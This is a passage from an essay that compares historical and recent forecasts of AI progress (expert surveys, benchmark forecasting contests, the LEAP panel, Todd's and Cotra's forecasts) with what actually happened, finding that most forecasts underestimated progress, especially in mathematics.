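| Machines can do any human work (Simon, 1965) | 1985 | Not yet |
| AI is substantially solved (Minsky, 1967) | 1990s | Did not happen |
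| A machine has average human intelligence (Minsky in Life, 1970) | 1973–1978 | Did not happen |
| A $1,000 computer has the brain's computing power (Moravec, 1988) | 2030 | Probably early, on his estimate of the brain |

When the prediction about a theorem came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, but few mathematicians outside that area had worked on it. OpenAI's May 2026 proof about distances between points is a much clearer case, and it came 59 years after the deadline.

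Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, based his forecast on hardware. He estimated that matching the brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second and projected when that much computing would become cheap. Ordinary graphics cards reached that speed in the late 2010s, sooner than he expected, but this did not make computers intelligent because people still had to work out how to use the power. Armstrong and Sotala found that many later forecasts also left out this step and assumed that AI would arrive once computers passed some number associated with the brain.

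### What the optimists got wrong

Simon and Newell recognized the difference between formal problems and judgement. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints passages in which they called a problem well-structured if someone could state it explicitly in numbers and solve it by known methods. They called other problems ill-structured, and thought that these included most important business decisions. For example, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy has to find words rather than numbers, and nobody can say exactly what makes a school system good. For most practical problems, no workable algorithm existed.

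They believed that computers had begun to solve ill-structured problems too, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often lead to a solution but don't guarantee one. Their best example was a program they had written with J. C. Shaw that discovered proofs of theorems. They also mentioned programs that distinguished the letter O from the letter A, designed small electric motors and played a fair game of checkers. Simon admitted that there were still very few such programs, but he concluded that in a "visible future" machines would handle the full range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

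The argument is weak at this step because theorem-proving was ill-structured only in lacking an efficient algorithm, a difficulty the program partly overcame. A theorem has an exact statement and a checkable proof, while a sick-leave policy has neither. The program was therefore good evidence that computers could search for solutions without a guaranteed method, but almost no evidence that they could work towards a goal nobody had defined.

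Even on formal tasks, early success was a poor guide to how much work remained. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead four moves, counting each player's moves separately, means considering 30^4 = 810,000 sequences. Looking ahead eight means considering about 656 billion. A program that plays basic chess may therefore need hundreds of thousands of times more computing to look twice as far ahead, unless it can ignore most of the moves. Deep Blue benefited from forty years of improvements in computer speed.

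According to Conversable Economist, the optimism of the 1957 speech suggests that the people who know a field best can be so excited by its advances that they understate the difficulties, but it doesn't show that later optimism is unfounded. A better reason for caution is that some present forecasters make the same inference as Simon and Newell. They have more evidence, though, because a single language model can already prove theorems, write programs and discuss a sick-leave policy, whereas each program of 1957 did one thing.

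### Hubert Dreyfus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked these predictions in a 1965 paper for RAND and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He compared claiming progress in AI to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. He thought experts mostly don't follow rules. A chess master sees at once which part of the board matters, and a listener understands an ambiguous sentence by drawing on everyday experience that nobody could write down as a list of facts. He therefore expected programs made of explicit rules to do well in simple, closed domains and fail elsewhere.

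*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses Dreyfus's criticism in detail as one of five predictions. He was right about the research programme of his time. Hand-written rules never produced general intelligence, and funding collapsed in periods known as AI winters. The machines that Simon and Minsky had promised did not arrive by the dates they gave.

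Dreyfus's predictions about what computers would be able to do by other means were much less accurate. In 1965 he observed that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program at MIT beat him. Deep Blue and AlphaGo later beat the world's best players at chess and Go. Language models now handle ambiguous sentences well, and they learned the necessary background knowledge from text, without anyone writing it down as rules. This fits Dreyfus's view that rules could not capture such knowledge, but refutes the conclusion that computers could not acquire it. Patel's complaint that models can't pick up the unwritten knowledge of a workplace is a similar but narrower argument, and it may fail in the same way.

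Sceptics can also avoid refutation by changing what they deny. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues in computer science would have agreed on signs that should alarm them, such as AI solving the Millennium Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He complains that when AI does something of this kind, people say that nobody doubted it could and promise to reconsider after the next milestone. A denial that shifts in this way can't be tested, and nor can a forecast that counts a task as procedural only after AI has done it.

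### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

A large collection of predictions is more informative than a few hand-picked embarrassing ones. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the future of AI and its dangers, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to one year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He counted each survey as one prediction and used its median respondent's date. Some forecasters had given dates only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI. He left those dates unadjusted because there were about as many of each kind. He also separated people with relevant expertise, such as in AI research or software, from journalists, writers and amateurs.

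| Group | Predictions | Human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 (34%) |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 (39%) |

The experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years. The distribution of waiting times, from each forecast to the predicted arrival of AI, was almost the same for experts and non-experts. It was also much the same for 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the AI winters of the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not visibly improve these forecasts. They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives because they hope it will save them from death. They found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their expected death.

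A date 16 to 25 years away is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make their work sound important but too far off to embarrass them during their careers. The study can't show that this was the motive, though. With groups of only 62 and 33 predictions, chance could also easily hide a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points between experts and non-experts. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala mainly measured how much the predictions disagreed and how closely they resembled past failures, and could not yet measure accuracy.

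Published predictions may not represent the field either, since someone who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. When the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI within forty years. They were right, but their answers together make up only one entry in a collection like this one.

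Armstrong and Sotala had independent reasons to expect bad forecasts. Research on expertise shows that people judge well when they get quick feedback, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to learn whether they were right. They also distinguished "grind", which only takes enough work and money, from insight, which takes a new idea. People can estimate how long grind takes. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis. Its age suggested that it would not be solved soon, and Alpöge and Claude proved it fourteen years later.

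A forecaster who always says AGI is twenty years away will eventually be right. Someone who said so in 2012 was predicting AGI in 2032, which is close to the Metaculus median as of early 2026. If AGI does arrive then, that forecast will have been correct, but always saying "twenty years" will be no more reliable a method than it was in 1970.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, avoids the bias towards people who publish predictions by contacting everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences. It ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and kept nearly all the questions the same in the first three, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Between 15% and 21% of the people it contacted for those three surveys replied.

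The main question asks when machines without human help will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question asks when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. Both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these years for a 50% chance:

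| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The researchers calculated these dates by fitting a smooth curve to three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, averaging the curves, and taking the year in which the average reaches 50%. The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents in 2023 also gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027, so an early arrival would not prove the average forecast wrong.

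The fourth survey, from December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. By then, the survey's answer about mathematics was already out of date.

### Milestones and what happened

The surveys also asked about specific achievements, which are much easier to score. The dates below are medians from the 2016 and 2022 surveys, as given in Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, except for one from the 2024 survey. Alexander judged the outcomes up to 2023.

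| Milestone | Median date (survey year) | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 (2016), 2027 (2022) | 2019 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 (2016), 2025 (2022) | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 (2016), 2025 (2022) | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 (2016), 2024 (2022) | Not by 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 (2016), 2027 (2022) | 2025 |
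| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 (2016), 2037 (2022) | 2026 |
| Solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics | about 2054 (2024) | 2026 |

The Putnam is a very hard mathematics competition for university students in the United States and Canada. In late 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best student had scored 90. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that survey respondents thought AI was about thirty years away from solving a major unsolved problem, with a Millennium Problem as the typical case. AI solved a Millennium Problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

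The 2016 survey's worst misses were on mathematical milestones, by 26 years for the Putnam and 40 years for publishable theorems. Alexander's 2023 scoring of the survey left these out because he could score only milestones that had already been reached or were overdue. On those, the forecasts looked remarkably good. Respondents had been too early on six and too late on six, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% confidence range.

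Respondents to the 2022 survey forecast badly even on easy questions. AI had reached nine of the milestones by 2023, all earlier than respondents expected, and eight fell outside the 90% range. Some had been reached before the survey. An AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the median forecast for that milestone in 2022 was 2027. Respondents did no better on things AI could not yet do, which counts against one explanation Alexander considers, that questions about existing abilities confused them. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that respondents had put between four and ten years away.

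Alexander suspects that many people answer with a number of years that sounds right instead of a date they have worked out. He cites Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasters always put transformative AI about thirty years away. If "six years" is the natural way to say that a problem is hard but solvable, people will say it in 2016 and again in 2022. Between those two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone slipped by three years, halfway between not moving and slipping by the full six years that had passed. Under this theory, the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck, because AI happened to reach several milestones in about the number of years that respondents usually give.

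The respondents also misjudged the order in which AI would master tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order. In the 2023 survey they expected AI to write a bestselling novel roughly 20 years before it proved a publishable theorem or solved a long-standing problem. They may have assumed that whatever is hardest for people would be hardest for machines. Few of them could have foreseen in 2016 how strongly training on checkable problems would favour theorems over novels.

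This mistake differs from Simon and Newell's. In 1957 theorem-proving seemed close, and they took that as a sign that everything else was too. By 2016 researchers had come to expect research mathematics to be one of the last things AI would do, so they would probably have taken success there as a sign that AI could do nearly everything. But when AI succeeded at research mathematics, it still had not beaten Angry Birds, at Alexander's last count.

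### How the wording changes the answer

A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. The forecast date for every job should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in all three surveys it was more than sixty years later. In 2023 the gap was 69 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before the question about every occupation, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate probably led them to give a later date for all occupations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but fear of wars or disasters can hardly explain a gap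 of seven decades.

A smaller change in the question also affected the forecasts. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. It asked the others for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For every task, the first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second after 34. The researchers also asked people what fraction of the distance to human level their own area had covered while they had worked in it, which gives another estimate if progress continues at the same rate.

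| Method, 2023 survey | Years to a 50% chance | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, respondents name the year | 17 | 2040 |
| Progress so far in the respondent's own area | 19 | 2042 |
| Every task, both wordings combined | 24 | 2047 |
| Every task, respondents name the probability | 34 | 2057 |
| Every occupation, both wordings combined | 93 | 2116 |

People can therefore cite the same survey to show that experts expect human-level AI within about 15 years, or that they do not expect it this century. The usual figure, 2047, is an average of two groups whose answers were 17 years apart, and it leaves out the question about occupations.

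With 2,778 respondents, the random error in the average is small, but a question's wording pushes everyone who reads it in the same direction. Asking more people would only measure that effect more precisely. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that analysts must also decide how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. These choices can affect the result, but not necessarily by much. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first gave the 2022 survey's date as 2059, only a year from the later figure.

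Such large effects suggest that most respondents had no settled view before they saw the question. Only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when AI would become smarter than people. They were experts in building AI systems, which is a different skill from predicting how quickly the field will advance. Grace and colleagues warn against treating the results as a reliable guide.

Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves because the wording stays the same. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 was statistically significant among respondents who named the year, and researchers from the two conferences covered in both surveys gave much the same answers as the rest. This is good evidence that AI researchers had come to expect faster progress. But the dates for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys moved by only one year on average, so respondents had revised their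 general expectation far more than their forecasts for individual tasks.

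## Forecasts of test results, 2021 to 2026, against what happened

A forecast of the best AI score on a named test by a named date is much less open to interpretation than the questions in the AI Impacts surveys. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2021, and enough of the dates have passed to compare the forecasts with the results. Most of the forecasts were too low, and the largest errors were in mathematics.

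### Steinhardt's contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, helped to create the MATH benchmark, a set of competition problems for high school students. In August 2021 his research group asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on MATH and three other benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, scored the first round:

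| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast. The forecasters also gave probability distributions, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

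The size of the MATH error is partly due to chance. The 50.3% result, from Google's model Minerva, came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for 2023 would still have been far too low, since the forecasters expected 21% and AI reached 69.6%.

Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. He didn't think it would have done the same for the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast 2026 MATH scores without such a limit. AI's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

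The forecasters could have found a precedent in LAMBADA, a language benchmark. One reader of Steinhardt's article pointed out that the best LAMBADA score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. Researchers had tried very few models on MATH by 2021, so a low score was weak evidence that higher scores would be hard to reach.

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second round in July 2022 and scored them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The June 2023 results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The MMLU result again fell far outside the Hypermind forecasters' range. In July 2022 their median forecast for the coming year was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing methods would give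 74.2%.

He listed possible sources of improvement and estimated what each would add. Most of them did contribute, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. Two results are few enough that his success could have been luck, but his reasoning was also mostly right.

### The 2022 tournament and the olympiad wager

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores a larger exercise, in which 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were experts in the subject. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. For the AI results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had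 assigned to what happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models raised all four results, so the table shows something closer to one big mistake about language models than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

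Part of the experts' advantage was that they were more up to date. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had missed that result, which came out close to the deadline, and that the AI experts may have heard of it in time.

Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate, weapons and disease, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. Both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So general skepticism about new technology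 can't explain their low forecasts for AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky also bet on the olympiad. Around the end of 2021 they were arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly, as Christiano thought, or in sudden jumps. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI could win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won the bet.

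The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about two to one, since he thought a gold medal twice as likely as Christiano did. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84. But both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so the wager is better evidence that well-informed people expected slow progress in mathematics than that progress comes in jumps.

The mix of problems in 2025 may have decided the wager. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the 2025 exam had only one hard problem, and it was exceptionally hard. A system that could solve every easy and medium problem but no hard ones would have solved five problems that year instead of the usual four. Four complete solutions earn 28 points, one short of gold in 2024. If AI had missed gold in 2025, Christiano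 would have won, even though AI earned perfect scores in July 2026.

### The LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The panel, known as LEAP, has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. The institute compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the general public.

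The first survey asked for the best score on FrontierMath. At the time, panellists saw a best score of 19%.

| End of | Public, median | Experts, median | Middle half of experts' medians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | 31% | 27–38% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 38% | 55% | 41–70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 50% | 75% | 60–90% | 94% by September 2026 |

The superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'. The forecasts for 2025 were reasonably good. A typical expert gave about a 25% chance of a score above 41%, so the actual score of 40.7% was high but not very surprising. The longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. A typical expert gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years before then.

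The panellists had to explain their answers. Some who gave high forecasts argued that mathematics suits language models because developers can check the answers and reward correct ones. Some who gave low forecasts thought that the fastest progress was over, or that there was too little human mathematics to train on. One mathematician doubted that programs that replicate linguistic patterns would ever excel at complex mathematics. The argument about checking has held up best. The ability to check answers also explains why a shortage of human proofs mattered less than the sceptics expected.

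LEAP also asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, and a quarter of the experts gave it less than 30%. AI solved one in September 2026. Still, these experts were much closer than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, who expected this to take about thirty years. LEAP's question was easier, though, because substantial help also counted.

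For programming, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert in the survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The superforecasters disagreed widely, and the top quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030.

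The forecast did miss, but the scores are less precise than they look. A reader of the institute's article noted that the test had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant it had solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast is also about the best score that any model achieves, and many models take the test, so luck tends to push the result upwards.

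In spring 2026 LEAP turned to METR's time horizons. It used the 80% horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

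On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly matched the other two.

If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 20 April, as it did before 2024, it would have reached 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is exactly the experts' median. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 7.5 hours. The panellists may not have done this calculation, but their answers fit the old trend two years after the pace had changed. METR's November estimate already implies an 80% horizon of around 8 hours, but METR used new tasks for it, so it does not settle the forecast.

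### A survey that came close

One large group did well. The AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to predict five benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Most respondents worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

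| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human reference solution = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |

Two median forecasts were almost exact, two were clearly too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast is the most striking because, about half a year after it was made, the median LEAP expert gave a lower figure for the same date.

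The survey was open when OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was lower than the score o3 had already reached by the end of 2024. The accurate overall median therefore depended on the people who answered later. LEAP's panellists were given a lower starting score, o4-mini's 19%, which Epoch AI had measured itself, and this may have lowered their forecasts.

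Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Nearly everyone underestimated AI companies' revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Todd's forecasts and his two explanations

Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, after publishing the argument for rapid progress described earlier. In October 2026 he scored his five formal forecasts. The results fell within his ranges for three of them, and the other two forecasts were much too low.

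One miss was FrontierMath, for which he predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. LEAP's question covered the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so he may have misremembered the date. If the 32% was for 2025, his forecast was one point above the median expert's and missed by 9 points. If it was for 2026, he missed by at least 62 points. The other miss was LiveCodeBench Pro. He predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but he reports that AI reached 53%, or eight of the 15 problems, by the end of 2025.

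He did better on time horizons, predicting an 80% horizon of about 6 hours by the end of 2026. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the same date, may have been too optimistic. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of 2027. He expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points instead of allowing for the S-curve that scores follow, so he underrated small gains from very low scores. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

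The first explanation accounts for more of the FrontierMath miss. The best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% eight and a half months later, at the end of December. Progress at the same speed for the same period again would have taken it to about 62% on a straight line or 67% on an S-curve. AI reached 94%. Using the S-curve would have raised the forecast by only five points. The remaining 27 came from progress nearly three times as fast as before, measured on the S-curve's scale. Todd acknowledges giving too little weight to further acceleration. The second explanation, the choice of curve, matters more when a score is still very low, as it was for MATH in 2021.

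### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are a useful test because she had recently erred in the other direction. Her forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, even though she came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. The longest horizon then was just under five hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she considered her forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, each of which METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. She now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year.

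METR's November figure of about a working week falls between her two forecasts. It is well above her January median and roughly at the top of her January range, but even at the faster doubling time it would reach only about 50 hours by the end of December. Her correction therefore looks too large, at least for public models on METR's new tasks. She had warned against taking the March measurement literally.

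Her other numerical forecasts were fairly accurate. She expected the best score on Epoch AI's capability index to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in the autumn. She expected about 80% on FrontierMath.

She also listed ten concrete achievements, two in each of five areas. She gave the easier one in each pair about an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and the harder one about 20%. In mid-August she scored them with help from two AI models:

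| Area | Easier achievement | August | Harder achievement | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a card game | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not yet |
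| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably |

Some people doubted that AI could write a mathematical paper alone. It had found the necessary results, but they thought it could not explain them well enough. Anthropic's December paper on the invariant subspace problem, signed by Claude, weakens that objection.

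Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her own table suggests a smaller lead. Her probabilities implied that AI would reach about four of the easier milestones and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By August it had reached three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones. AI was well ahead of schedule in mathematics, but Cotra thought it was roughly on schedule in logistics and video.

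### How the groups compare

The public usually expected the least progress. Its median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 25 points below the experts', and it expected AI to handle 8-hour tasks seven years later than the experts did. The groups' shortest-range forecasts were closer to each other than to the actual results. For FrontierMath at the end of 2025, the public's and experts' forecasts were four points apart, and the experts' was almost ten points too low.

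Superforecasters did worse than AI experts in 2022, about the same in summer 2025 and slightly better on time horizons in 2026. Their usual methods may explain the 2022 result. On most questions in that year's tournament, little changed or the existing trend continued, and a forecaster who expects that will score well on average. But expecting it leads to large errors when a new model scores seven times the previous best.

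Murphy and colleagues found no consistent difference between computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. Knowing how AI works evidently did not help much by itself. The people who came closest had followed recent results and worked out their numbers from them. They include Steinhardt in 2022, Todd on time horizons, and most of the later respondents to the AI Digest survey. This evidence may be skewed, because people who forecast badly have less reason to publish their scores.

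Todd thinks AI company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that allowing six to 18 months for what they expected within six would have produced good forecasts. This is his overall impression, since the leaders did not answer the same questions as the panel.

### Why the errors ran mostly one way

A good median forecast should be too low about as often as it is too high. The forecasts here were too low much more often, but their errors were not independent. The same few advances, above all the training of reasoning models, raised scores on nearly all the tests at about the same time, so a forecaster who did not foresee them would have guessed too low on most of the tests.

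Benchmarks also make low forecasts look worse than high ones, because the best score on a test can't fall. A forecast of 12.7% for MATH, made when the record was 6.9%, could have been at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. This explains why the largest errors were underestimates, though not why underestimates were so common.

Todd's explanation for his own forecasts probably applies to many others. When progress speeds up, anyone who averages the old rate with the new one will forecast too low until the old rate drops out of the average. After a slowdown, the same method would give forecasts that are too high. Past forecasts that were too low are therefore a poor reason to raise every new one by a fixed amount, and Cotra's March correction shows how easy it is to overdo it.

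Forecasters also overestimated AI progress at times. Progress on altered images was slower than the Hypermind forecasters expected. The SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 was seven points below the median AI Digest forecast, and Cotra's forecasts for that year were too high on most benchmarks.

### Whether tasks that are easy to specify are easier for AI

Forecasters need questions that someone can settle later, so they prefer tasks with an exact description and a clear measure of success. Developers can also train AI on such tasks more easily. Cotra says she chose her ten achievements partly because they were easy to specify, and thinks this made them disproportionately easy for AI. The record shows that people underestimated progress on tests, but if she is right, it may be weak evidence about progress on work that nobody can turn into a test.

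Her results only partly fit this. AI solved all the olympiad's exact problems, but it is nowhere near organising a wedding, which involves caterers, guests and changing plans. She blames poor reliability and judgement. But AI probably managed to make a passable visual novel, although there is no exact standard for one, and it did not come close to a top player at Slay the Spire 2, even though the share of games won is a clear measure.

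The card game is less of an exception than it seems. A clear measure of success helps mainly because developers can train against it, and Cotra's conditions ruled out special training on the game. They also ruled out any guides to the game in the training data, so the AI had to learn by playing. Pokémon was easier in this respect, since the internet is full of guides to it.

Naam's comparison of benchmarks with employees' own tasks at OpenAI and Google supports the same conclusion. Predictions of success rates on those tasks based on METR's trend would have been much too optimistic, whereas forecasts of benchmark results have usually been too pessimistic.

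Revenue is the best evidence on the other side. Forecasters underestimated it too, although nobody can train a model directly to increase a company's sales. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion by July. Customers were evidently finding the systems useful for real work sooner than the forecasters expected. That doesn't require the systems to have good judgement, because customers can supply it themselves and pay for AI to do the rest.

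## Forecasts of general ability, and what a track record can support

High scores in mathematics and programming don't show when AI will match top people at everything else. The most detailed attempt to date this is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Eli Lifland and other forecasters in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company around the beginning of 2027. It then speeds up research enough to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by the end of that year. The scenario gives figures for many points along the way, so the forecasters could start checking them within months.

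According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was the single most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast, but his median had already moved to 2028 and other authors had later medians. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. The most likely year can come before the median because AI could arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier.

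### How the authors graded AI 2027

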